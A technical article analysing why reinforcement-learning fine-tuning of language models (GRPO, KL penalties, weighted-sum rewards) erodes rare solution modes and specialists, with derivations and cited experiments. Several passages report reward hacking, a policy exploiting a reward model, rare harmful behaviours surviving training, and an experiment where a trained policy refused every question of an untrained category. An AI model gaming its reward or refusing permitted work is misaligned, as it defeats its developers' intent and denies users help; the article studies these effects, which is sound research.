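# Preservation of Rare Behaviours under Scalar and Multi-Objective Reward in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning

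## Rare behaviours, reward vectors and how training uses them

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model answers many prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use it to improve mathematical reasoning, programming, tool use and conformity with human preferences. The reward often has several components, such as correctness, format and length. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the usual practice is to add them into a single number, called a scalar reward. Multi-objective methods keep the components separate for at least part of the calculation.

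Reinforcement learning fine-tuning tends to improve a model's first answers, but some answers it could once produce become hard to obtain. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models on each question, allowing up to thousands of attempts. Across all the questions, each starting model solved more that its trained version missed than the reverse. Adding rewards together may cause such losses, but so may the sampling process, which operates under any reward, including a plain check of right or wrong.

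### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

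Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely adopted algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns rollouts into an update by comparing them with one another. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 of them in the original experiments), and a program or a second model scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every rollout, which expresses how much better it scored than its group:

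advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list containing both numbers and text. The reward is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. Of four rollouts, two filter out the text and call a built-in maximum function, one loops through the list keeping a running maximum, and one crashes. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. Each working program has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.5 = +0.5, and the crashing program has an advantage of (0 − 0.75) / 0.5 = −1.5.

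Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The optimiser raises the probability of those tokens in their context if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative, with larger magnitudes giving larger steps. Clipping limits the change by removing any gain from moving a token's probability further once it has moved more than a set fraction from its value at sampling. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the policy close to a reference model. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the process repeats.

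If all four programs had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed only the penalty to the update. The formula also has no term for how a program works. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that all correct responses share one advantage under GRPO. In this group, the update therefore reinforces filtering twice and the running maximum once, and this imbalance can grow from update to update.

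### Reward vectors and weighted sums

A single pass-or-fail reward discards detail that the tests have already produced. A reward component is one separately measured aspect of a response, and a response's scores on all components form its reward vector. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) lists several natural sources of such vectors: individual test cases in programming, steps in questions that require several facts, and the tool name and arguments in a call to external software.

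Scalarization turns the vector into one number, usually by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results (a weighted sum). The developer chooses the weights before training. For the reading-comprehension benchmark MuSiQue, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave the final answer three times the weight of each supporting passage.

In the list-maximum task, the reward could have two components. The first is the share of tests with unusual contents (text, empty lists) that a program passes. The second is the share of tests with very long lists that it passes within a time limit. Four candidate programs might score as follows.

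| Program | Odd contents | Long lists | Equal-weight sum | Pareto-optimal | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything, compares every pair of items | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| Calls the built-in maximum with no checks | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| Some checks, moderate speed | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | yes | no |
| Few checks, slow | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | no | no |

A response is Pareto-optimal if no other response beats it on one component without losing on another. The "few checks, slow" program is not Pareto-optimal because the moderate program beats it on both components. A response is supported if it is the best one under some range of weights. The moderate program is Pareto-optimal but unsupported, because when two weights add up to 1, one of them is at least 0.5, so one of the lopsided programs always scores 0.5 or more against its 0.49. The numbers come from Bahlous-Boldi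 and colleagues, who note that every method that scores responses only through weighted sums misses unsupported responses in the same way. The equal-weight sum also gives the two lopsided programs the same score, although they fail entirely different tests.

### Three senses of "rare"

The word "rare" has three meanings in work on the loss of rare behaviours. The first is a rare mode, a kind of answer that the policy seldom samples for a given prompt. If the policy filters the list in 95 of 100 rollouts and keeps a running maximum in the other five, the running maximum is a rare mode for that prompt.

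Deciding whether two outputs are different modes is partly a matter of judgement. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) applied JPlag, a plagiarism detector for source code, to programs for a nearly identical task. Two programs with the same structure but different variable names had a similarity of 1.00, while a program that looped and one that filtered had a similarity of 0.68. Word overlap reversed this ranking, with 0.45 for the first pair and 0.56 for the second, so a count based on wording would have treated renamed copies as different programs.

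A specialist is a response that scores very well on some reward components and poorly on others, such as the pair-comparing program with its vector (1, 0). The policy may produce a specialist often or rarely, since the definition depends only on scores. Evolutionary algorithms protect specialists by niching, which uses rules that make similar solutions compete with each other or share reward.

An uncommon category is a class of inputs or labels that rarely appears in the training data. If almost every training prompt asks for Python, a prompt asking for the same function in Fortran belongs to an uncommon category, whatever the answer looks like.

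One behaviour can be rare in one of these senses and common in another. The pair-comparing program is a specialist, yet the policy may write it nine times out of ten. The running maximum may appear in only one rollout in a thousand, yet it is not a specialist if it passes every test. Fortran prompts are uncommon, but the policy may give the same answer to them every time, so that a single mode dominates. A remedy for one kind of rarity may not work for another. Extra Fortran prompts would not by themselves bring back the running maximum in Python, and a bonus for unusual strategies does little for a policy that has been trained on very little Fortran.

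### When a behaviour counts as lost

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero as long as the scores are finite. As Wu and colleagues observe, every finite response that the generation rules permit therefore keeps some probability. (Some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which can reduce that probability to zero in use.) A "lost" behaviour therefore has to mean one that is too improbable to appear in the samples drawn, so whether a behaviour is lost depends on the number of samples.

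A rare behaviour can be missing from nearly every training group but still appear in nearly every evaluation that draws many more samples. A behaviour with probability s appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is one in a thousand, a group of eight rollouts, the size used for training in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026), has a less than 1% chance of containing the behaviour. A group of 64 has about a 6% chance, and the 4,096 attempts per question that Wu and colleagues allowed in some of their mathematics tests have about a 98% chance.

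A policy may also keep the ability behind a behaviour it has lost. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports an experiment on arithmetic problems in which a trained policy completed a designated family of solutions in only 1.8% of free samples, but in 21.2% when the experimenters supplied the opening step. Much of the loss was therefore in starting the solution. This result is in tension with *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes a collapse that permanently discards latent abilities. However, the reason that paper gives for expecting no recovery still applies: training cannot reward a valid alternative once it stops appearing among the rollouts.

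### Measures of survival

The most direct measure is the probability of a mode, which researchers estimate by sampling many responses, sorting them into modes and counting. This requires a workable way of telling modes apart, and a sample of n responses gives little information about probabilities far below 1/n. The measure also mixes changes in variety with changes in overall accuracy. Suppose that before training the policy solves the list task by filtering in 10% of rollouts and by a running maximum in another 10%, and that after training the figures are 78% and 12%. The running maximum has become more probable, but its share of correct answers has dropped from half to about 13%.

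Yu and colleagues measure the change in shares using the effective number of modes. They consider only responses that reach the right answer by valid reasoning and group them by strategy. They then compute the entropy of the shares (−Σ q ln q, where q is the share of each strategy) and take its exponential. If all strategies are equally common, the result is the number of strategies, so two at 50% each give 2. The shares of 87% and 13% in the example give about 1.5. They define mode collapse as the concentration of probability on a substantially smaller effective number of valid modes. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones does not count as collapse if the shares stay the same.

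The effective number of modes is least sensitive to the rarest modes. If one strategy has a 99% share and another has 1%, the effective number is 1.06, and losing the rarer one entirely lowers it only to 1.00. If two strategies swap shares, the number does not change. Accuracy can also rise while the effective number falls. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 71.8%, while its effective number of modes fell to 89.6% of its original value. They ran each training method once at each of two sizes of one model family and used a model to judge whether the reasoning was valid, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

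Many evaluations report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, which doesn't require sorting answers into modes. The standard estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draws n samples, counts the c correct ones and computes 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct answers among ten samples, the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 0.67 and underestimates the true value on average.

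The choice of k in pass@k can reverse a comparison between models. On a puzzle task about counting legs, Wu and colleagues found that a trained model solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model led by 40% to 30%. A large k is therefore more informative about rare correct answers, but Le Bronnec and colleagues stress that a policy that repeats near-copies of one program can have the same pass@k as a policy that writes several different ones. An average over questions can also hide changes in which questions are solved. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, each model solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same.

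For graded scores, the counterpart of pass@k is best@k, the highest score among k samples after scalarization. A specialist affects best@k only if it has the top score under the chosen weights. With equal weights, best@2 is 0.5 both for a pool of the two lopsided programs from the table and for a pool of two copies of a program that scores (0.5, 0.5).

The distance between reward vectors distinguishes those pools. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues sum the absolute differences between two responses' reward vectors, component by component, and average over all pairs in the pool. The two lopsided programs are 2 apart and the two copies are 0 apart. But (0, 0) and (1, 1) are also 2 apart, although the first program adds nothing to the second. Distance therefore has to be read alongside quality. On MuSiQue, GRPO cut the average distance from 0.634 to 0.054 while the best score among 30 samples rose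 from 0.423 to 0.728. The measure can also miss the loss of a rare mode entirely, because two programs that use different strategies but pass the same tests are 0 apart.

The natural measure for uncommon categories is accuracy within each category, but it is noisy when a category has few test cases. When one input can have many labels, researchers often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels that the model finds). Micro-averaged F1 pools the counts for all labels, so common labels dominate it. Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each label. Suppose one diagnosis applies to 99 notes and another to a single note. A model that predicts the first for exactly those 99 notes and never predicts the second has a micro-F1 of 0.995 and a macro-F1 of 0.5.

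In medical coding, the assignment of standard diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes, reinforcement learning has widened the gap between micro-F1 and macro-F1. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained models on notes with their correct codes and then applied GRPO, with the F1 of each note's code list as the reward. On the full code set of one hospital database, GRPO raised the micro-F1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 49.5 to 53.3 but lowered its macro-F1 from 11.8 to 10.8. For a 4-billion-parameter model, both rose, micro-F1 from 52.0 to 58.6 and macro-F1 from 20.0 to 20.6.

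*Code Like Humans* (2025) explains that macro-F1 depends heavily on the long tail of infrequent codes. But because macro-F1 is a plain mean, a gain on one code can hide the loss of another. It also covers only the codes in the test. Wang and colleagues used a version of the data that leaves out every code with fewer than ten training examples, so their macro-F1 doesn't measure performance on the rarest diagnoses.

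## Mathematical analysis: why a rare behaviour fades under a single reward

A policy can lose a rare mode even when there is only one reward and the rare mode earns as much of it as the common one. The loss comes from how softmax probabilities respond to gradient updates, not from adding up reward components, and training on small groups of rollouts adds to it. Most of the mathematics describes a simplified policy that chooses directly among a few modes for one prompt, ignoring individual tokens and treating each mode as if it had its own parameters.

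### The update to a single mode

Each mode i has a logit z_i, the number that softmax turns into a probability w_i:

w_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If mode i earns reward r_i, the mean reward is R = Σ_j w_j r_j. Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on R. Raising z_i increases w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and lowers every other probability w_j at the rate w_i w_j. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them gives

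dz_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R)

The bracket is the mode's advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The factor w_i in front of it causes the problem, because it makes a common mode's logit move further than a rare mode's for the same advantage.

The log of the ratio between two modes, log(w_a/w_b), equals z_a − z_b, so it changes at the rate w_a(r_a − R) − w_b(r_b − R). If both modes earn the same reward r, this simplifies to

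(w_a − w_b)(r − R)

In the list-maximum task, suppose the policy filters out the text in 50% of rollouts, keeps a running maximum in 5% and writes a crashing program in 45%. The mean pass-or-fail reward is then 0.55, and the log-ratio of filtering to the running maximum grows at 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20 per unit of training time. Filtering therefore becomes more common relative to the running maximum, even though the two programs are equally good.

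The table shows how this example changes as accuracy rises, with all crashing programs counted as one mode. The last two columns are for the natural gradient, a different update rule.

| Accuracy | Filtering : running maximum, ordinary gradient | Running maximum, share of all rollouts | Filtering : running maximum, natural gradient | Running maximum, share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (start) | 10 : 1 | 5.0% | 10 : 1 | 5.0% |
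| 90% | 25 : 1 | 3.4% | 10 : 1 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 82 : 1 | 1.2% | 10 : 1 | 9.0% |

The ordinary gradient never pushes down the logit of the running maximum. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, exp(z) has grown by about 10% for the running maximum and about ninefold for filtering. Because softmax probabilities sum to 1, a mode whose logit barely rises becomes less likely relative to one whose logit rises quickly.

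The gap widens more slowly as errors disappear, because r − R shrinks towards zero. In the example the rate falls from 0.20 at the start to about 0.01 at 99% accuracy. If every rollout were already correct, nothing would move at all. Concentration among correct modes is therefore a side effect of removing errors, and how far it goes depends on how many errors there were to remove and how long training continues. In the limit of endless training the commonest correct mode takes everything, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, note for a model of this kind. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.)

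Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same equation and describe a feedback loop. The mode with the largest product of probability and advantage becomes more probable relative to the others, which makes its next update larger. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the initial values of these products determine which mode the policy collapses to.

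Their account of which program wins is too strong when rewards differ, because the loop assumes a fixed advantage. Suppose filtering earned only 0.8 and the running maximum still earned 1. The mean reward would be 0.45. The logit for filtering would rise at 0.175 and the logit for the running maximum at 0.0275, so the worse program would lead at first. But as filtering spreads, the mean reward climbs towards 0.8 and filtering's advantage shrinks towards zero. The running maximum still has an advantage of almost 0.2, so it begins to catch up.

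*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proves the general result for a policy that mixes several fixed strategies and learns only their weights. Every strategy with less than the highest reward eventually vanishes, and among those that share the highest reward, any initial lead keeps growing. A rare mode that is better than all its rivals therefore eventually takes over, but the proof assumes exact gradients and unlimited time. With only the 0.8 and 1.0 programs left, the better one needs about eight times as long to reach half of the rollouts from a 1% share as from a 10% share, and a training run may end long before then.

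### The natural gradient and the replicator equation

Equally good modes drift apart because of how the update measures the size of a step. Ordinary gradient ascent treats a change of 1 in any logit as equally large, although changing a rare mode's logit barely alters the distribution. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. It does so by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for softmax has w_i(1 − w_i) on its diagonal and −w_i w_j elsewhere. The ordinary gradient derived above is exactly this matrix times the list of rewards. Undoing the multiplication leaves dz_i/dt = r_i, apart from a constant added to every logit, which softmax ignores. The probabilities then follow

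dw_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R)

This is the replicator equation from population biology, where w_i is a type's share of the population and r_i is its fitness. The log-ratio of two modes' shares changes at the rate r_a − r_b. If their rewards are equal, the ratio stays fixed, so in the table the running maximum grows from 5% to 9% of rollouts as the crashes disappear. Unlike natural selection, the ordinary gradient gives the more common of two equally fit types an extra advantage.

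The natural gradient maximises the same expected reward but leaves equally good modes in their starting proportions. This narrows the claim in Sinha and colleagues' abstract that collapse follows from maximising expected reward, whatever the optimisation algorithm. The abstract also says that the log-ratio changes linearly with the reward difference, which is true of the replicator equation but is not what the paper proves. d'Aliberti and colleagues locate the cause more precisely. Once every answer is correct, the expected value of a right-or-wrong reward is the same however probability is divided among the correct answers, so the concentration must come from the optimisation. When two modes differ in reward by a constant amount, however, the ratio between them grows exponentially under the replicator equation.

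*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares how two equally rewarded actions change under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and under maximum likelihood, which directly raises the log-probability of given answers. REINFORCE scales each action's update by that action's own probability. Maximum likelihood lacks this factor, and the log-ratio of their probabilities changes at −2(w_a − w_b). In the list example this is −0.9, so the rarer program would catch up. But maximum likelihood needs examples of both programs to train on, and a policy that has stopped writing one of them supplies none of that program. Replaying stored answers, as d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, avoids this problem. Sinha and colleagues instead cancel the factor w_i by dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency.

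A real language model follows neither equation exactly, because its modes share parameters and common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter separately. The equations show a pressure that exists in the simplest case, and experiments are needed to measure its strength in a full model.

### What small groups add

The equations so far use expected updates, but each actual update is computed from sampled rollouts. A rare mode gets a large update when it is sampled. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that the change to a sampled action's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, and presents this as a mechanism for learning quickly from surprising events. The logit of a 1% mode therefore moves by 0.99 times its advantage when the mode is sampled, and that of a 50% mode by 0.5 times. But the 50% mode is sampled 50 times as often. Averaged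 over all rollouts, the update from a mode's own samples is 0.0099 times the advantage for the rare mode and 0.25 times for the common one, which is about 25 times as large.

A mode with a probability of 0.01 appears in a group of eight rollouts only 7.7% of the time. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that the expected size of its update shrinks along with its chance of appearing. If no advantage is larger than B in either direction, the expected absolute value of the gradient for a mode with probability π is at most

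2Bπ(1 − π)

The proof averages over two cases. A rollout belongs to the mode with probability π and then changes the mode's logit in proportion to 1 − π; otherwise, with probability 1 − π, it changes the logit in proportion to π. Each case contributes π(1 − π), so the bound is 2Bπ(1 − π). This is 0.5B for a 50% mode and about 0.02B for a 1% mode, and it approaches zero as the mode disappears. The lemma applies to the simplified policy and leaves out the KL penalty, clipping and shared parameters.

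A rare correct behaviour must appear in the group to get a positive update, but appearing doesn't guarantee one. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight are also correct, every advantage is zero. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its rollouts to a rare correct mode, 1% to wrong answers and the rest to a common correct mode. Only about one group in 190 then contains both the rare mode and a wrong answer to compare it with.

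Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, how strongly it reinforces a correct rollout depends on how hard the prompt is. A correct rollout has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only success among eight rollouts, and about 0.35 when seven of the eight succeed. A rare solution is therefore reinforced strongly on a prompt the policy usually fails, but weakly on a prompt it usually solves, which is where the policy has a variety of correct answers to lose.

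Two methods can calculate advantages from rewards differently and still train a policy in the same direction. d'Aliberti and colleagues compare two relatives of GRPO: Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward. In their model, the expected updates of both methods are positive multiples of the same gradient, so for a single prompt they follow the same path at different speeds.

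The same authors looked for the predicted loss in trained models. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has tasks with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a checking program that identifies the solution in each response. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL on five kinds of task, and measured the chance that two correct answers to the same prompt were different solutions. This chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks, the number of test prompts the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22, after training with Dr. GRPO.

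More sampling helped very little in their experiments with a smaller model. The chance that two correct answers differed rose from 0.004 to 0.008 with 24 rollouts per group instead of 16, and to 0.013 with the original group size and 50% more training. These results fit the vanishing-signal account, since a group of 24 is still unlikely to contain a mode whose probability has fallen to one in several thousand. They don't isolate the cause, because training also changes the probabilities of unsampled answers through shared parameters.

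### How far a KL penalty protects rare modes

With a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty of strength β, training maximises the expected reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the starting model π_ref. At the best policy, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response y, since otherwise moving some probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Rearranging gives

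π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The ratio between the probabilities of two modes is then their ratio in the starting model multiplied by exp((r_a − r_b)/β). If the rewards are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the ratio is unchanged for any positive β, so the ten-to-one ratio in the list example would still be ten to one after training. If the rare mode has a slightly lower reward, the effect depends heavily on β. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the rare mode's relative probability by 0.37 when β is 0.1, and by about 0.00005 when β is 0.01. A minor length term in a summed reward could easily produce a gap of that size.

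The formula also keeps the probability of every response above zero, as softmax does anyway. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) relies on this property to rule out mode collapse in a system where one model learns to write faulty reasoning steps and another learns to detect them. But a mode can still become too rare to appear in samples. If two modes start out equally common and differ in reward by 0.1, then with β at 0.01 the higher-reward mode ends up more than 20,000 times as common as the other. The weaker mode would have a 17% chance of appearing even once in 4,096 samples. Juneja and colleagues also caution that although their system has an equilibrium, gradient-based training may not find it.

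*KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, a 2026 conference paper by Anthony GX-Chen, Jatin Prakash and colleagues, presents the opposing view. Under the formula, the optimum itself can be concentrated in two ways. Weak regularisation turns small reward differences into very large probability ratios, as in the example above. And when the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the starting model's imbalance, so a mode with a 0.1% share of the correct answers at the start still has 0.1% at the end. A better optimiser would not fix this, because a policy that reached either optimum exactly would still show little variety.

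*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers what happens when the policy cannot reach the optimum. With a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty, every distribution over correct answers is equally good. With the penalty, the optimum approaches the "filtered model" as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its correct answers scaled up in proportion. In the paper's example, the starting model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers 0.25 each. The filtered model gives the correct answers 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

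A network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent the filtered model, so training can only approximate it. Dymetman compares two candidate approximations. The first stays close to the filtered model but is wrong 7% of the time, while the second is wrong only 2% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. The second gains 0.05 in expected reward but incurs a larger KL penalty, by about 0.78β on his figures, so it has the higher objective when β is below about 0.064. From comparisons like this, he argues that lowering β to gain accuracy concentrates a limited policy on fewer and fewer correct answers. He constructed the candidates by hand, so they show that the trade-off can favour concentration, but not how often a real network faces it.

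The penalty is also slow to restore a rare mode. It acts through the same softmax gradient as the reward, so its restoring push is multiplied by the mode's probability. Suppose the running maximum has dropped to 0.1% of rollouts and all other rollouts are correct. With β at 0.01, the penalty closes the log-ratio at a rate of about 0.0001, whereas the ratio opened at 0.20. The starting proportions would return in the long run, but a training run of ordinary length might show almost none of the recovery. This supports the more modest claim by Sinha and colleagues that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. Dymetman notes that some recent recipes drop the penalty entirely.

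### Predicting the change in real training runs

Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, used a version of these equations to forecast how its model would change. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model trained first on example answers and then with GRPO and related methods. The forecasts concern behaviours such as unnecessary formatting, which can appear in answers to many prompts. These behaviours are modes in the broad sense of recognisable ways of answering.

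A forecast needs two measurements from the model before reinforcement learning begins. The first is the share π of rollouts that show the behaviour. The second is its selective advantage g, the number of within-group standard deviations by which rollouts with the behaviour outscore the others. The behaviour's log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), then change at approximately

2κηgπ(1 − π)

A few dozen scored groups are enough to estimate π and g. The constant κη represents the learning speed of the training recipe. The company fitted it on one completed run and reused it for the others. A behaviour should spread if g is positive, decline if g is negative, and stay at its initial share if g is near zero.

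Reflection AI calls this a replicator-type equation and credits the idea to population genetics, but the factor π(1 − π) comes from the ordinary softmax gradient. If rollouts with the behaviour score g above the rest, their advantage over the group mean is g(1 − π) and the advantage of the others is −gπ. Weighting each advantage by the frequency of its rollouts and subtracting the second from the first gives 2gπ(1 − π). Under the replicator equation itself, the log-odds would change at a constant multiple of g, however rare the behaviour was.

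The company also applied the reasoning to the reward itself, predicting that each component would rise at a rate proportional to the spread of rewards within a group until it reached the best result obtainable from k samples of the starting model. Across 318 post-training runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains that followed, accounting for about 62% of their variation. Predictions from the best-of-k ceiling alone had a correlation of 0.46, accounting for about 21%.

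This is good evidence that measurements at the start predict much of what training does, but it is indirect evidence about rare modes, because the 0.79 describes gains in reward components, not changes in the share of any behaviour. For unwanted behaviours, Reflection AI reports that the equation predicted whether each would spread or decline under different reward functions, but it gives no correlation or error rate. Its account of the method describes no wrong forecasts, so how often the equation predicts the wrong direction is unknown. The published results also don't test the factor π(1 − π) against a constant rate, and the survival of rare modes depends on that difference. Reflection AI did all the runs itself.

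The report also describes changes that the equation would have difficulty predicting. After training on tasks that required follow-up questions, the model began to ask unnecessary ones in unrelated conversations. The equation describes each behaviour by its own frequency and reward, and has no term for spillover between tasks. In an early version of the recipe, scores on the company's conversation test rose and then collapsed as the policy exploited weaknesses in the reward model. An advantage measured at the start of training would not reflect these exploits, because the policy had not yet found them.

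Reflection AI applied the same reasoning about rare behaviours to abstention. The company wanted the model to decline factual questions it could not answer, and set rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. But the starting policy rarely abstained, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. The company therefore first trained the model on examples, 66% of which were abstentions. For reinforcement learning, it then chose questions whose sampled answers earned different rewards, and required at least one abstention among the answers to the harder questions. The rate of confident errors fell during this second stage of training. The report does not compare this with a run that skipped the initial examples, so the company's view that they were needed is untested.

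### Rare unwanted behaviours

The bound of 2Bπ(1 − π) limits the absolute size of the update, so it applies to penalties as well as rewards. The process that removes rare good answers therefore also helps rare bad ones persist. If a policy does something harmful in one of every thousand rollouts, a harmful rollout grouped with seven good ones receives a strongly negative advantage of about −2.5, but nearly all groups of eight contain no harmful rollout and give no direct signal against the behaviour.

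Under Reflection AI's equation, correction slows as a behaviour becomes rarer. For a constant disadvantage, reducing a behaviour from 1% to 0.5% of rollouts takes about nine times as long as reducing it from 10% to 5%. Going from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 87 times as long, whereas under the replicator equation all three halvings would take nearly the same time. Training against a common fault should therefore make fast progress early, followed by a long tail in which the fault becomes uncommon without disappearing. Reflection AI names heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting as targets of its forecasts. A small sample of rollouts readily reveals such behaviours, so its success with them is weak evidence about the tail.

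A behaviour that is rare per rollout can still appear many times in a large run. Reflection AI generated more than 100 million rollouts while training Beam, so a fault that occurred in one rollout per million across all prompts would have appeared about 100 times. Each appearance would have counted against the fault only if the scoring procedure detected it, and would have contributed a tiny part of the total update.

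A rare unwanted behaviour that earns a high reward can also stay hidden at first and then spread quickly, because it grows faster as it becomes more common. *SimHack* (2026) proposes a method for forecasting the onset of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the intended task. The method fits a model of behavioural change to earlier training runs, then simulates a planned run many times from the starting policy's measured behaviour and records when hacking appears. One term in the model amplifies or suppresses existing tendencies, as in Reflection AI's equation, and a second adds new changes that the update causes. The second term matters for rare behaviours because, without it, a behaviour with an initial frequency of zero could never appear in the simulation.

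Unwanted behaviour that training never triggers receives no direct penalty, and it can spread if it accompanies something the reward favours. Barzdukas and colleagues built an example by teaching a one-billion-parameter model two strategies, Alice and Bob, in equal proportion. Alice answered multiple-choice questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked "Distribution: B", while Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. They then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name.

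The policy came to use Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on the A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on the B questions. Training included no B questions, so no rollout contained an unwanted refusal of one, yet the trained policy refused them all. The example combines two senses of rarity, since the fault belongs to a mode and appears only on a category of input missing from training. Because the experiment linked the strategies to the question labels by design, it shows that such hitchhiking is possible but not how common it is.

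Shared parameters can also have the opposite effect. d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that shared parameters allow training to affect a mode that appears in no current rollout. Penalties for common faults may therefore weaken similar rare faults, just as rewards for common solutions may strengthen similar rare solutions. The simplified equations cannot show how large that effect is because they give each mode its own logit.

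## Mathematical analysis: what is lost when several rewards are added up

Summing several reward components causes losses beyond those that occur under a single reward. These additional losses affect specialists, whether the policy produces them often or rarely. They do not directly affect uncommon categories of input, because GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt.

### Different answers with equal sums

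A weighted sum gives many different reward vectors the same total. With ten pass-or-fail tests of equal weight, a program can have any of 1,024 reward vectors but only 11 totals. Of these vectors, 252 have a total of 5, and two programs with that total may pass entirely different tests. The same happens with graded scores. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the other rollouts in a GRPO group stay fixed, a rollout's advantage depends on its reward vector only through the sum.

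*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan et al., 2026) calls this profile aliasing. Its example has reward components for correctness, format and length. With equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer [1,0,0], a well-formatted wrong answer [0,1,0] and an answer that is only short enough [0,0,1] all get the same reward.

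Unequal weights can break such ties, but only by ranking the answers. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give each of the eight possible results on three tests a different total. A program that passes only the first test then scores 4 and ranks above one that passes only the other two and scores 3.

A tie makes two specialists equally good modes, but the rarer one declines only because the softmax gradient favours the more common one. In the list-maximum task, suppose 50% of rollouts handle odd contents but are too slow for long lists, 5% do the reverse, and the rest fail at both. With equal weights, the ratio between the two specialists follows the same path as before, rising from 10:1 to 82:1 by the time 99% of rollouts pass one kind of test. Unlike in the earlier example, where both programs did the same job, the policy here gradually stops producing programs that are fast enough for long lists.

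GRPO discards more information when it divides by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues work through groups of two rollouts with two pass-or-fail reward components. The totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, so when one rollout satisfies neither component, the other gets the same advantage whether it satisfies one or both. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 for (0, 1) and ±1 for (0, 2). But [1,0] and [0,1] would still get the same advantage, because both add up to 1.

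### When a specialist loses

With equal weights, a specialist with the vector [1,0,0] scores 0.33, below the 0.6 of a generalist with [0.6,0.6,0.6]. The generalist scores 0.6 under any weights that add up to 1, while the specialist's score equals the first weight, so the specialist is better whenever the first weight is above 0.6. If every weighting is equally likely, this happens 16% of the time. With three such specialists, one for each component, one of them would beat the generalist 48% of the time.

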